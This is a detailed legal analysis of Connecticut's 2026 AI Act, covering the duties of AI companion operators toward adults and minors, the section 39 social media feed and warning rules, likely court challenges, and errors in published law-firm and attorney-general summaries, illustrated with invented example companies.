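The text gives that view a good deal of support. "Able to" describes what a product can do, so an assistant isn't exempt just because most people use it for spreadsheets. An assistant that recalls a user's exam and asks how it went has something like a relationship with her. Its maker can't rely on the business exclusion, because people use the assistant for all kinds of purposes. The exclusions also suggest that the legislature thought its definition was broad, since a definition that covered only artificial friends wouldn't need an exclusion for a bank's chatbot.

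But a "relationship" should mean more than a stored record, since a shopping site also stores last year's purchases. The exclusion for smart speakers mentions sustaining a relationship alongside outputs "likely to elicit emotional attachment", which suggests that the drafters had emotional bonds in mind. Much of what section 6 forbids is also how a chatbot would act if it were posing as a friend or lover.

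An assistant that remembers past conversations and has a chatty manner probably counts as a companion under SB 5. One that starts every conversation afresh arguably doesn't, unless users keep returning to the same long thread.

**Model suppliers.** The last exclusion exempts a company that supplies a model to someone else and doesn't "solely determine" how it reaches end users. If Larkspur's characters run on a licensed model, Larkspur has the duties and the licensor normally doesn't. The exclusion makes more sense if it requires another business between the supplier and the user. The maker of a general assistant might argue that it qualifies even without one, because its users help determine the use case, but that argument would also exempt Larkspur, whose users choose what to talk about.

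### Duties toward users of any age

Section 5 protects adults as well as minors. Larkspur needs a protocol that does the following:

1. uses evidence-based methods to detect when a user clearly expresses a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence;
2. prevents the characters from encouraging any of these;
3. refers the user to suitable help, including the 988 suicide prevention line;
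4. if the user expresses such a risk again after that, refers her to mental health services in a way that fits clinical best practice.

The fourth step has a drafting problem because Section 4 defines a mental health service as one "provided by an operator". Read literally, this would require Larkspur to refer users to its own therapists, and it has none. The legislature surely meant a referral to outside professionals.

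Larkspur must post the protocol prominently on its website, where the attorney general can compare it with what the characters do. It must also take reasonable measures to stop its characters from claiming to be human. If an adult asks Larkspur's sea captain character whether it is a real person, it can't say yes, even in a role-play the adult set up.

A separate duty to tell users that they are talking to AI applies only if a reasonable user would think the companion was a person, according to the law firm Hunton. Most people who open a well-known assistant don't think that. Where the duty applies, the operator can either keep a written label on the screen throughout or show a notice at the start of the day's first conversation and repeat it during continuous use, at least every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. The label is simpler because it needs no timer and doesn't depend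 on the user's age.

### What companions may not do with minors

If the user is under 18, section 6 requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the companion from:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, disordered eating, or unlawful use of alcohol or drugs;
- discouraging her from seeking help from a mental health professional or an appropriate adult;
- engaging in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction with her;
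- offering mental health services, unless it is designed for that and meets conditions on clinical practice, accountability and disclosure;
- using manipulative techniques intended to prolong the interaction, or otherwise optimizing engagement at the expense of these rules.

The manipulative techniques listed in the Act include simulating distress when a user wants to leave. For example, a 15-year-old tells a Larkspur character that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be so lonely without her. The list also includes excessive praise, advice to keep secrets from parents, and hints that the user must buy the character a gift to keep its affection. Each counts only if it is intended to extend the interaction, so a tutoring chatbot can still tell a student that her proof is excellent.

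The ban on romantic interaction has no such condition. It doesn't cover an assistant that helps a student write about *Romeo and Juliet*, but it arguably covers one that plays Romeo while she rehearses Juliet's lines. The attorney general seems unlikely to sue over that.

Under the enacted section, the test is whether the operator has taken preventive measures. Sidley quotes a stricter test, under which an operator can't offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion is capable of the listed conduct. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research also refers to what a companion is capable of. Almost any language model would fail such a test, because a determined teenager can get one to say nearly anything. The enacted section doesn't name an industry standard, and the industry might set a low one for itself. The safest course for a small company is to compare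 its protections with those of the largest operators and keep records of its tests.

The operator must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. Section 6 doesn't require a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion.

### When an operator has reason to believe a user is a minor

The rules on minors apply if the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18. Larkspur knows this if a minor entered her birth date, and has reason to believe it if she tells a character that she is in ninth grade. That is probably true even if no employee reads the chats, because otherwise an automated service would hardly ever have reason to believe anything about its users.

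General statistics are weaker evidence that someone is a minor, because the test concerns "the user". If a survey found that a fifth of Larkspur's users were teenagers, the company still wouldn't have reason to believe that any particular user was a teenager. It would be hard for the company to deny having reason to believe this if the figure were four fifths.

Section 6 doesn't require age checks, as Sidley observes. Section 39 is good evidence of this, because it does expressly require platforms to use reasonable methods to determine age. Section 6 also doesn't require operators to search conversations for clues about age. But an operator that avoids asking gives up some protection. Under section 6, an operator doesn't violate the conduct rules if it knew or had reason to believe, before providing the companion, that the user was an adult. Larkspur can't easily use this defense without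 any information about age.

A typed birth date may be enough for a tax assistant, but it is less convincing for an app that is full of cartoon characters and advertises on channels popular with 14-year-olds, because the company has good reason to expect false dates. Sidley describes the defense as covering a business that "reasonably determined" the user's age, which suggests some investigation. The enacted text requires only a reason to believe the user is an adult, so a payment card or years of adult account history might be enough.

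The two standards can conflict. Suppose a girl enters 1990 as her birth year in January and mentions in March that she is 14. A court would be unlikely to accept that the January date protects Larkspur forever, even though the defense depends on what the operator believed "before" providing the companion. Larkspur provides the companion again each time she opens the app, and by April it has reason to believe she is a minor. It should move her to a protected mode as soon as it notices what she said.

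An operator can avoid most of these questions by giving every user the protections for minors. The maker of a homework tutor would lose almost nothing by doing this, but Larkspur's adult subscribers may be paying for romance. Larkspur therefore needs two modes and a way to decide which users get each, so the law may lead to age checks even though it doesn't require them. The defense doesn't cover the parental tools, so Larkspur should offer those on every account.

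### Whether parents can sue under section 6

The attorney general "solely" enforces both sections 5 and 6, but section 6 lacks section 5's two further clauses against private suits. A parent's lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate. Courts generally assume that different wording in neighboring sections is intentional, and letting families sue over the rules that protect children would make sense. An analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research lends this some support. It describes all the companion rules as enforced solely by the attorney general, but mentions the bar on private suits only for the rules on the protocol, claims to be human and notices.

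That isn't enough to overcome the word "solely". A private CUTPA suit over a breach of section 6 would be an attempt to enforce section 6, and "solely" would have no effect if anyone with a loss could bring such a suit. In section 39, where the legislature left private suits open, it didn't reserve enforcement to the attorney general. The drafters seem to have added section 5's extra clauses out of caution.

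The difference could matter more in a negligence case. Parents have already brought such cases without a companion statute. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's negligence and product liability claims proceed against the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her son's suicide. In Connecticut, a plaintiff can sometimes prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like her from that kind of harm. Section 6 suits that argument well when the plaintiff is a child. Larkspur would reply that this amounts to private enforcement, and a court might agree. The company's reply would be stronger under section 5, which says it provides no "basis" for a private right of action.

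So Larkspur shouldn't treat the attorney general as its only risk. Its records of what it tested and fixed would be useful evidence in either kind of case.

### Which platforms section 39 covers

Section 39 covers any website or app that, as a significant part of its service, recommends, selects or prioritizes text, images or video that users post or share. It excludes platforms that mainly facilitate the sale of goods and those that schools use under a student-data contract. Larkspur's feed of users' conversations qualifies. The Act defines a platform to include any portion of one, so the company can't easily argue that the feed is only a minor part of its chat app.

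Connecticut's enacted definition of a covered platform may reach further than the legislature intended, because it doesn't require personalization. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research includes personalization in its description of a covered platform, and California's similar law includes it in the definition. A knitting forum that puts popular posts first is prioritizing what users share, even if everyone sees the same page. The rule on personalized feeds wouldn't affect it, but the health warning and annual report requirements would. The attorney general may never enforce the health warning requirement against such a forum, but its owner can't be sure of that from the text.

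### What changes for a 15-year-old in 2028

Suppose a 15-year-old in New Haven opens Larkspur on January 3, 2028. The company must already have used "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" methods to determine whether she is a minor. If it finds that she is, it needs a parent's verifiable consent before it shows her a feed based on information about her or her device. Without consent, she can still search, read private messages and see posts from accounts she has chosen to follow, but Larkspur probably can't use her viewing history to rank those posts.

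Even with consent, Larkspur must by default limit her personalized feed to one hour a day, though a parent can change that limit. It must also, by default, let only people she is connected with see her posts or message her. Notifications about recommended posts can arrive only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time unless a parent agrees to other hours. Larkspur can still deliver a friend's message at midnight because it isn't a recommendation. Larkspur must also block "sensitive content", which the Act defines as content that breaks the platform's own rules and which most platforms would remove anyway.

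The most noticeable change for minors will be a warning that the Surgeon General has linked social media with significant mental health harms and that nobody has proved it safe for young people. On a minor's first visit to a platform each day, the warning must fill at least 75 percent of the screen for thirty seconds, and the user can't dismiss it. After three hours of use, and after every further hour, it must return on at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds unless the user closes it. Someone who spends five hours on the platform in a day would therefore see four warnings.

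If Larkspur tries to determine a user's age and can't, section 39 requires it to presume that the user is an adult unless it actually knows otherwise. That presumption applies only to the feed rule. Larkspur must still show the warning to everyone except users it "has reasonably determined" not to be minors. A 40-year-old whose age it can't determine would therefore get the personalized feed but also see the warning for thirty seconds every morning.

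Larkspur must delete the information it collects for age checks and parental consent immediately after each attempt, unless another law requires Larkspur to keep it. It can't charge minors more or give them a worse service because they lack the personalized feed, except where that is necessary to comply.

The first annual report covers 2027 and must include the average time Connecticut users spent on the platform, broken down by age and hour of day. Larkspur can't reconstruct those figures if it didn't record them, so it had reason to start logging them on January 1, 2027, rather than wait until 2028. It could argue that a law not yet in force can't require records for 2027, but setting up a log is easier than arguing the point.

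### Legal challenges to similar laws

Nobody appears to have challenged section 39 in court. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, has sued over many similar state laws. Its website listed no Connecticut case on November 13, 2026, when *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a suit over that state's warning labels. The industry may still oppose section 39. NetChoice has also asked a federal judge to block New York's rules on personalized feeds and overnight alerts, only about two months before they start (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026). If it follows similar timing in Connecticut, it might sue in late 2027.

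The rule on personalized feeds has the best prospects in court. California's SB 976 also requires a parent's consent for such feeds and limits them to an hour a day by default. Judge Edward Davila refused to block those provisions for Meta, TikTok and YouTube in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated August 5. He held that the companies hadn't shown that their feeds are speech, because an algorithm that predicts what will keep someone watching is only "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". An appeal by Google and Meta was pending in September, according to MediaPost's *California Battles Google, Meta Over Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

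Even if a feed isn't the platform's speech, teenagers may have their own right to receive what it recommends. Mackey (2026) argues this for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*. The argument also applies to Connecticut's rule, although teenagers who lose the recommendations can still find the same content by searching for any post or following any account.

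That distinction may also separate Connecticut's law from Virginia's. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) blocked a law that limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent allowed more. Connecticut's hour applies only to the personalized feed. The Virginia judge also objected that the law favored some subjects by exempting news, sports, entertainment, shopping and gaming sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026). Of those categories, Connecticut's Section 39 exempts only shopping. A divided appeals court left Virginia's law blocked, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reported. In June 2026, another federal appeals court ruled in favor of Ohio's law restricting minors on social media. The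 technology blog Techdirt attacked that decision as moral panic.

Other parts of section 39 look legally weaker. Judge Davila had earlier blocked California's limits on notification hours and its annual disclosure requirement, and Connecticut has versions of both. Connecticut's private-account default is legally safer because the appeals court allowed California's version to take effect, according to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC.

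The warning requirement is the provision most likely to be struck down. A court has already blocked a similar requirement in Colorado, as Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes, and NetChoice is also challenging one in Minnesota. It argues that these laws force companies to deliver the state's message. Governments can usually require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, and Connecticut could point out that the Surgeon General did issue a warning in 2023. But how much social media harms teenagers is disputed, and a warning that fills most of the screen for thirty seconds gives a lot of room to the state's view.

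The lawsuits in New York and Vermont are the most relevant to Connecticut because federal appeals from all three states go to the same court. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports NetChoice's objection that Vermont requires "proportionate" age checks without clearly defining them or protecting a company that picks one method over another. Connecticut doesn't define "commercially reasonable" either, but it presumes that users of unknown age are adults, which gives platforms some of the protection NetChoice says Vermont's law lacks. If the appeals court rules on feeds or warning labels before 2028, its decision will bind federal judges in Connecticut.

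## Where published guidance departed from the Act's text

By September 2026, at least three law firms had published alerts with duties, defenses or dates that the enacted text does not contain. The attorney general's notice of September 16 also gave two wrong starting dates. A compliance officer who read these summaries instead of the 74-page Act could have misunderstood what it required.

VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill (2026), in *AI Regulatory Roundup*, wrote for the law firm Kelley Drye on May 8, a week after the House passed the bill. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) appeared on June 1, and Holland & Knight published their alert on June 2. Here are some of the statements beside the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted:

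| Published statement | Enacted text | Cost of relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Holland & Knight: employers must explain adverse decisions and let people correct their data | Sections 7 to 12 require neither | Needless work |
| Holland & Knight, VanDruff and colleagues: the employer's notice must mention a right to opt out | Nothing about opting out, but the notice must give the tool's trade name, the data and its sources | Needless work, and a missed duty |
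| Holland & Knight, VanDruff and colleagues: users or their parents can sue over the AI companion rules | The attorney general "solely" enforces them | Needless caution |
| Holland & Knight, VanDruff and colleagues: companies can join a safe harbor program | No such program | False comfort |
| Faegre Drinker: large generators must embed provenance data from October 1, 2027 | From October 1, 2026 | A missed duty |
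| Faegre Drinker: a mandatory cure period runs until September 30, 2027 | The attorney general "may" send a cure notice, and only about the employment notice rules | False comfort |
| Faegre Drinker: a company that complies has a presumption of reasonable care | No such presumption | False comfort |
| Connecticut Attorney General: chatbot rules begin October 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Needless hurry |
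| Connecticut Attorney General: the employer's written notice begins October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2027 | Needless hurry |

### Rules that the Senate dropped in April

Holland & Knight and VanDruff and colleagues mostly described the bill as it stood before the Senate rewrote it on April 21. In the Connecticut General Assembly's committee bill of February, known as LCO 1886, employers would have had to explain adverse decisions from October 1, 2026. A Connecticut General Assembly (2026) substitute of April 2 delayed that duty by a year. Senator Maroney then narrowed it in a Connecticut General Assembly draft amendment, and the final version left it out:

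| | Committee bill, February | Committee substitute, April 2 | Early draft amendment | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices start | October 1, 2026 | October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Notice mentions opting out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Only if the tool used a third party's data | No |
| Appeal | If the decision used incorrect data | No | No | No |
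| Cure notice | None | Optional, with no end date | Optional, with no end date | Optional, for violations through December 31, 2027 |

Holland & Knight's alert matches the April 2 substitute. Both include an opt-out notice but no right to appeal. In both, the employment duties start in October 2027, and employers must describe the "general nature" of a tool that interacts with people. No other version in the table fits all four points.

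VanDruff and colleagues made an understandable mistake in linking to a committee version. The legislature did not assign the public act number until May 11, so on May 8 the final text was probably available only as a separate amendment. Anyone who opened the latest file labeled as the bill's text would have got the committee's version. The right text could still be found, since Schwartz described the cure rule correctly in early May. Holland & Knight have less of an excuse because they wrote after the governor had signed the Act.

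The explanations would have been the most expensive of these duties, none of which is in the Act. If 300 people applied to Brass City and its recruiter read 40 applications, the company would have had to write to the other 260 people to explain why the software scored them as it did. That work might still be useful if Brass City also hires in Colorado, which will require something similar.

The error about the notice is worse, because it could lead an employer to break the law. Holland & Knight says the notice covers the use of the tool, the decision's purpose and nature, and the right to opt out. An employer that used this list in October 2027 would leave out the product's trade name, the categories of data and how the tool assesses them, and the source of the data. It would also tell applicants about an opt-out right that, as Holland & Knight itself points out, does not apply to employment.

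For a company like Larkspur, the main error in the guidance is about lawsuits. The committee substitute let users and parents sue for actual and punitive damages, and set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Both provisions were still in a later General Assembly draft whose employment sections already had their final wording, so legislators removed them very late. A company that believed the old version might bar minors altogether to avoid suits that the Act doesn't provide for, although it could still face a negligence claim.

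Two other leftover provisions concern AI developers. Holland & Knight wrote that frontier developers must take immediate action to eliminate dangers that staff report. The February bill required this, but the Act requires only a reporting process and updates on what the company has done. Both firms also described the rule that developers must label synthetic content as having no minimum number of users, so the maker of a small image generator could have spent money on labels that Connecticut doesn't require of it. InkOwl, with 1.4 million users, had to embed provenance data starting October 1, 2026. VanDruff and colleagues gave the start date as October 1, 2027, so InkOwl would have started a year late if it followed them.

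The Senate removed a safe harbor program that would have let companies apply to the Department of Consumer Protection for approval and get at least ten days to correct alleged violations. The closest provision in the Act is a pilot program to evaluate outside verification of compliance, so a company that delayed its preparations until it could join the safe harbor would have had no safe harbor to join.

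Neither firm mentioned the rules on social media feeds, which the Senate added in the same amendment. A platform that relied on either alert wouldn't know it had anything to prepare for 2028.

### Defenses from a bill that failed in 2025

Faegre Drinker's alert mostly follows the enacted text. It gives the right signing date, quotes the anti-bias testing clause accurately and warns that testing is not a safe harbor. However, its date for provenance data is a year late, which may be the costliest error in the three alerts. If InkOwl had relied on that date, it would have sent out unmarked images for a year, with a possible penalty of $5,000 per wilful violation and no right to a cure notice. The date may be left over from the committee's labeling rule, which was to start on October 1, 2027. A copy of the page from November 19 still had the wrong date.

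The firm's paragraph on enforcement describes a mandatory cure period, a presumption of reasonable care, and a defense for companies that find a violation through adversarial testing, fix it within 60 days and follow a recognized risk management framework. It also refers to "integrators" and to a definition of "algorithmic discrimination". None of this appears in Section 12 or in the employment sections of the two committee versions, and the February bill had no cure period.

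The closest match is the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Senate bill that failed after Lamont threatened a veto. It uses the phrase "developer, integrator or deployer", and its definition of algorithmic discrimination has a similar exclusion for companies that test their own systems. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the bill, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers, integrators and deployers would have had to use reasonable care from October 1, 2026. A one-year cure period starting that day would end on September 30, 2027, which matches Faegre Drinker's description. The paragraph therefore probably came from the 2025 bill or from notes on it.

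The idea had appeared even earlier, in a 2024 bill that gave companies a 60-day right to cure until June 30, 2026, and a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they complied (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Such a presumption is useful only where a law imposes a duty of reasonable care, and the Act's employment sections require specific disclosures instead. The Senate had removed the reasonable-care provisions from the 2025 bill by May 15 of that year (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2025). That bill then got no further than the House calendar (BillTrack50, 2025).

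Brass City would get little from the supposed cure period even if it existed, because it would end the day before the notice duty begins. The danger is that a company like InkOwl, whose duties started in 2026, might assume it could fix any problem after a warning. A company that adopted a risk management framework to get the defense may still benefit from better testing, but it shouldn't expect the attorney general to drop a case because of the framework.

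Faegre Drinker also told companies that they "must implement governance programs, risk assessments, and clear disclosures". Only the disclosures are a general feature of the Act. Holland & Knight contradicted this advice a day later, correctly saying that the employment rules require no risk assessments and that the law does not address algorithmic discrimination.

### The attorney general's September notice

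The Connecticut Attorney General told consumers on September 16 that they would have additional rights "beginning October 1, 2026", and listed seven items under the Act. Five are about chatbots and children, and those rules begin on January 1, 2027. Another is the employer's written notice, which is required from October 1, 2027. Only the item on employment discrimination covers a provision that took effect on October 1, 2026.

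The office gave a separate date, January 1, 2027, for data brokers to register under the companion privacy law. Most readers would therefore conclude that anything without its own date started on October 1, although a lenient reader could take the date in the opening sentence as the first of several.

An employer that believed the press release had 15 days to write its notices. To write an accurate one, Brass City would have needed details about PickList that Elmfield did not have to supply for another year. A notice based on guesses could have misled applicants, though an accurate early notice would have done no harm. The press release could not make the duty start earlier, so Brass City did not violate section 10 if it sent no notice.

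The wording of the list could cause more lasting trouble than the dates:

- The office wrote that companies offering chatbots "to children" need a protocol for signs of self-harm. Section 5 requires one for users of any age, so an adults-only companion app that relied on the notice could miss the duty in January.
- It wrote "chatbots" where the Act covers only AI companions. A bank could waste time preparing a customer service bot that the Act excludes.
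- It described the employer's notice as applying to decisions about the terms, privileges or conditions of employment. An employer could easily think that this left out job applicants, who are probably the largest group entitled to the notice.

The office also left out provenance data, layoff disclosures and the protections for frontier developers' staff, all of which began on October 1. The office wrote that the new requirements "include" the seven items on its list, so a company can't treat the omissions as exemptions. A complete list of business duties would have made the consumer notice much longer. But the notice was also addressed to businesses and came from the office that enforces the Act, so a compliance officer would naturally trust it over a law firm's alert.

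### When the governor signed the Act

Lamont signed the Act on May 27, 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history gives that date, and the last page of the public act reads "Approved May 27, 2026". Holland & Knight gives May 29 as the signing date. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) gives May 11, the day the bill received its public act number. A CBIA article posted on May 28 gives May 11 as the day the legislature passed the bill and describes it as still awaiting the governor's signature. Readers may also see June 2, the day Lamont signed House Bill 5222, which repealed the Act's subscription section.

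Getting this wrong does a business no harm, because its duties start on fixed dates. April 21 is a more useful date for judging a summary, because the Senate adopted the final wording that day and the House did not change it. A summary from early May can therefore be accurate, while one from June can be out of date if it relies on earlier wording.

### How to check a summary against the Act

A compliance officer can catch most of these errors in under an hour:

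1. **Open the right document.** The legislature's page for Senate Bill 5 has committee versions, draft amendments and the public act. The right one has "Public Act No. 26-15" at the top of each page and the governor's approval at the end.
2. **Check the name of the employment tool.** The Act calls it an automated employment-related decision "technology". The committee versions call it a "process", as do Holland & Knight and VanDruff and colleagues. A summary that uses the old name probably describes the old rules too.
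3. **Find the section behind each duty or defense.** In the committee substitute, section 11 required explanations of adverse decisions. In the Act, section 11 is about trade secrets.
4. **Read the verb and the date in the sentence that creates the duty.** "May" in section 12 is what makes the cure notice optional, and the date in a section's heading can be a year earlier than the duty.
5. **Look for later laws.** The public act still contains the subscription rule that Public Act 26-100 repealed, so a summary can match the text perfectly and still be wrong.

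Finding the same claim on several websites does little to confirm it. Mondaq reposted Holland & Knight's alert, so a search for the supposed right of parents to sue would bring up the same mistake twice, apparently from two publishers.

Automatic summaries can also mix versions of a bill. BillTrack50's AI summary of the 2026 bill includes both the provenance rule, which the Senate added in April, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Office from the committee bill.

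## What companies did before October 1, and whether waiting was reasonable

Law firms published much advice on preparing for October 1, 2026, but there is very little public evidence of what businesses did with it. Many employers could reasonably have done little that outsiders would notice, because the Act did not require most of them to send or file anything on that date.

### What law firms told businesses to do

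Most advice began by telling businesses to list the software they already used. In National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026), Robinson Cole told them to include easily overlooked AI features that vendors had built into other products. For the Hartford Business Journal's *CT businesses face AI compliance deadlines under sweeping new law* (2026), Jones interviewed lawyers from three more firms. One of them, Russell Anderson of Pullman & Comley, urged clients to list their AI platforms, policies and procedures, and to make sure they could prove compliance in writing.

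The table counts the steps that six firms recommended: Robinson Cole, Davis Wright Tremaine, Kilpatrick Townsend and the three firms in Jones's article.

| Step | Firms | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Write or revise policies | 4 | Robinson Cole, Davis Wright Tremaine, Pullman & Comley, Harris Beach Murtha |
| List the tools | 3 | Robinson Cole, Davis Wright Tremaine, Pullman & Comley |
| Review vendors or their contracts | 3 | Robinson Cole, Davis Wright Tremaine, Pullman & Comley |
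| Involve several departments | 3 | Robinson Cole, Davis Wright Tremaine, Harris Beach Murtha |
| Match each tool to a provision | 1 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Map where tools process personal data | 1 | Robinson Cole |
| Test for bias | 1 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Start with the two or three biggest risks | 1 | Carmody Torrance Sandak & Hennessey |
| Name one person responsible for each tool | 0 | None |

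Kilpatrick Townsend's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* set out the duties and dates but recommended no steps. Advice on vendors was more common than the table shows. At least six other firms, including Mintz and ArentFox Schiff, also told employers to question their vendors or revise their contracts.

Surprisingly, none of the six recommended naming an owner for each tool. A company might decide in September that its chatbot falls outside the Act, but the marketing team might add a feature in March that brings it under the Act. Someone has to know that the September decision depended on the chatbot not having that feature.

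The Act doesn't require any business to keep an inventory. The Future of Privacy Forum described its employment rules as requiring "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment". An inventory is the easiest way to find out which duties apply, but it works only if the company checks each tool against the enacted text, because some advice went beyond it. Davis Wright Tremaine, for example, also told employers to prepare explanations of adverse decisions, which the Act doesn't require.

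### A 300-person company in Hartford

Suppose Nutmeg & Spade, an invented seller of garden tools, has 300 full-time employees in Hartford. It uses three products that might fall under the Act:

- a résumé ranker that it licenses from a vendor, whose 25 highest-scoring applications are the only ones the recruiter reads;
- an app, for which 40,000 subscribers pay $6 a month, that identifies plant diseases from photographs and answers questions about gardening;
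- a bot on its website that handles orders and returns.

The ranker is an automated employment tool because its scores decide whose applications the recruiter reads.

The app falls outside the subscription and provenance rules because it doesn't generate images, audio or video. Even if it did, its 40,000 users are far below the threshold of one million. It does converse with people and may remember their gardens, so the company must also consider the rules on AI companions. Those rules exclude any "narrow, task-specific tool" that deals with a discrete topic, as long as its primary function isn't to discuss mental health. An app that keeps to gardening should qualify for this exclusion.

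The bot qualifies for the customer service exclusion as long as the company doesn't market it as a companion.

Nutmeg & Spade therefore had nothing to file, post or send under the Act on October 1. Two new rules did apply to it. If a rejected applicant files a discrimination complaint, the company can't use the software as a defense. If the company sends the state a WARN notice, it has to say whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change.

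A sensible order of work would have been:

1. **By October 1, 2026.** The personnel manager lists the tools, finds out how the recruiter uses the scores, and starts saving each score, the cutoff and the software version. She also decides whether to test the ranker for bias and tells whoever drafts layoff notices about the new question. The app's product manager confirms that it generates no media.
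2. **By January 1, 2027.** The customer service manager and the product manager check that the bot and the app still qualify for their exclusions from the companion rules.
3. **Before the ranker's license renews.** The purchasing manager gets the vendor to promise the information that the applicant notice will need.
4. **In June 2027.** The personnel manager checks whether the legislature has changed the notice rules, then writes the notice.
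5. **By October 1, 2027.** She puts it on the application form.

The first group of tasks was mostly good practice rather than a legal requirement. Saving the scores was urgent, though, because a rejected applicant has 300 days to file a discrimination complaint, and if the vendor updates the ranker in that time, running the same résumé again could produce a different score.

The company could safely defer the written notice, and it had no reason to rebuild the app's checkout.

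This list covers only the Act. Changes to the state's privacy law took effect on July 1, so businesses faced two significant deadlines within three months, as Jones pointed out. A company with one lawyer or none therefore had good reason to follow the advice of Carmody's Sherwin Yoder and work on the largest risks first. Nutmeg & Spade's largest risk under the Act was the ranker.

### What businesses are known to have done

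CBIA has the clearest record of activity among business groups, and most of that activity was lobbying. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (CBIA, 2026), published a week after the House vote, reports that the association opposed the employment sections. Chris Davis, its vice president of public policy, worried that they could "unintentionally penalize employers for using common, lawful tools". The association was most concerned about small and mid-sized employers without large personnel departments.

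Davis's warning is too strong for a company like Nutmeg & Spade, because the Act lets it keep using the ranker and discrimination was already illegal. But the concern about small employers is partly justified, because a firm with twelve employees has to get the same details from its vendor as a large insurer does, with much less bargaining power. Jones also noted that small businesses may lack the technical knowledge to hold vendors accountable.

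CBIA said its lobbying had won clearer definitions, limits on disclosure, protection for trade secrets and enforcement by the attorney general rather than private lawsuits. The group also supported the Act's training programs, including the expansion of the Connecticut AI Academy, which offers resources to small and midsize businesses.

Business groups also passed on guidance. On May 13, CBIA reposted *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (Schwartz, 2026), a summary of the workplace rules. The Connecticut Hospital Association included Jones's article in its news clips on June 1. Many employers could therefore have learned about the law months before October 1, but the reposts are not evidence that anyone changed a contract, a form or a product.

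CT Mirror covered the law and the new privacy rules on September 28 (Lockhart, 2026, *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*). Two days later, the University of Connecticut's student newspaper reported that companies selling AI subscriptions would need written notice and proof of acceptance before renewing them (Bunnell, 2026, *New AI regulation law goes into effect Oct. 1*). Bunnell described the repealed rule, so Nutmeg & Spade's product manager could have read the article and concluded that the gardening app had one day to comply.

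A brief web search found no survey of how ready Connecticut businesses were, and no named company that described its preparations for October 1. The closest evidence is that OpenAI and Google were embedding origin data in generated images, but they began before Connecticut passed its law.

This doesn't show that companies ignored the Act. Nutmeg & Spade could have completed every task due by October 1 without any public record of it, since companies don't usually announce that they have started saving applicants' scores or asked a vendor for better terms. Some companies may have done the work to comply with another state's law and never mentioned Connecticut.

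Better evidence should start to appear in 2027. Operators of AI companions must post their crisis protocols on their websites from January 1, so a researcher could count how many have. From October 1, 2027, anyone applying for a job in Connecticut will be able to see whether the employer gives a notice.

### Reasons to wait

The best reason to wait was that the notices were not due for another year. Law firms wanted employers to move faster. Fisher Phillips wrote in May that employers "need to start preparing now", although it also explained that some obligations would not begin until October 2027. An employer that wrote its notice in the summer of 2026 would probably have had to revise it, because vendors update their software and companies change how they use it.

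The legislature might also change the rules, as it had already done with subscriptions. The 2027 session runs from January 6 to June 9, so legislators have time to amend the employment notice requirements before they take effect. Legislators will have less opportunity to help operators of AI companions, whose duties begin five days before the session opens.

Amendments may add duties rather than remove them. *코네티컷 AI법 10월 시행…해고 때 AI 관련성 공개 의무, 챗봇 규제는 2027년부터* (송, 2026), a Korean news report from October 2, mentions that legislators had signaled further regulation. When Attorney General William Tong announced the new rights in September, he said that states like Connecticut would have to "keep updating and strengthening our laws", according to his office's notice. Anderson told Jones that he expected narrower bills on specific harms over the next two to four years. The Act also creates a working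 group whose tasks include proposing legislation on the use of AI.

CBIA may instead push for exclusions. It complained that the employment sections contain none for employers already subject to overlapping discrimination laws or industry standards, and it asked businesses to share their experience with policymakers. Such an exclusion could help a bank or hospital, but it is only a possibility. An employer hoping for one could reasonably wait until June to write its notice, provided it already had the necessary information.

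A company also has little reason to wait for the Act's regulatory sandbox, a proposed program for testing AI products under lighter rules. The state's economic development commissioner has until January 1, 2028, three months after the employment notices start, to recommend the legislation needed to set it up.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (The Next Web, 2026). The order can't itself repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with federal law or places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce.

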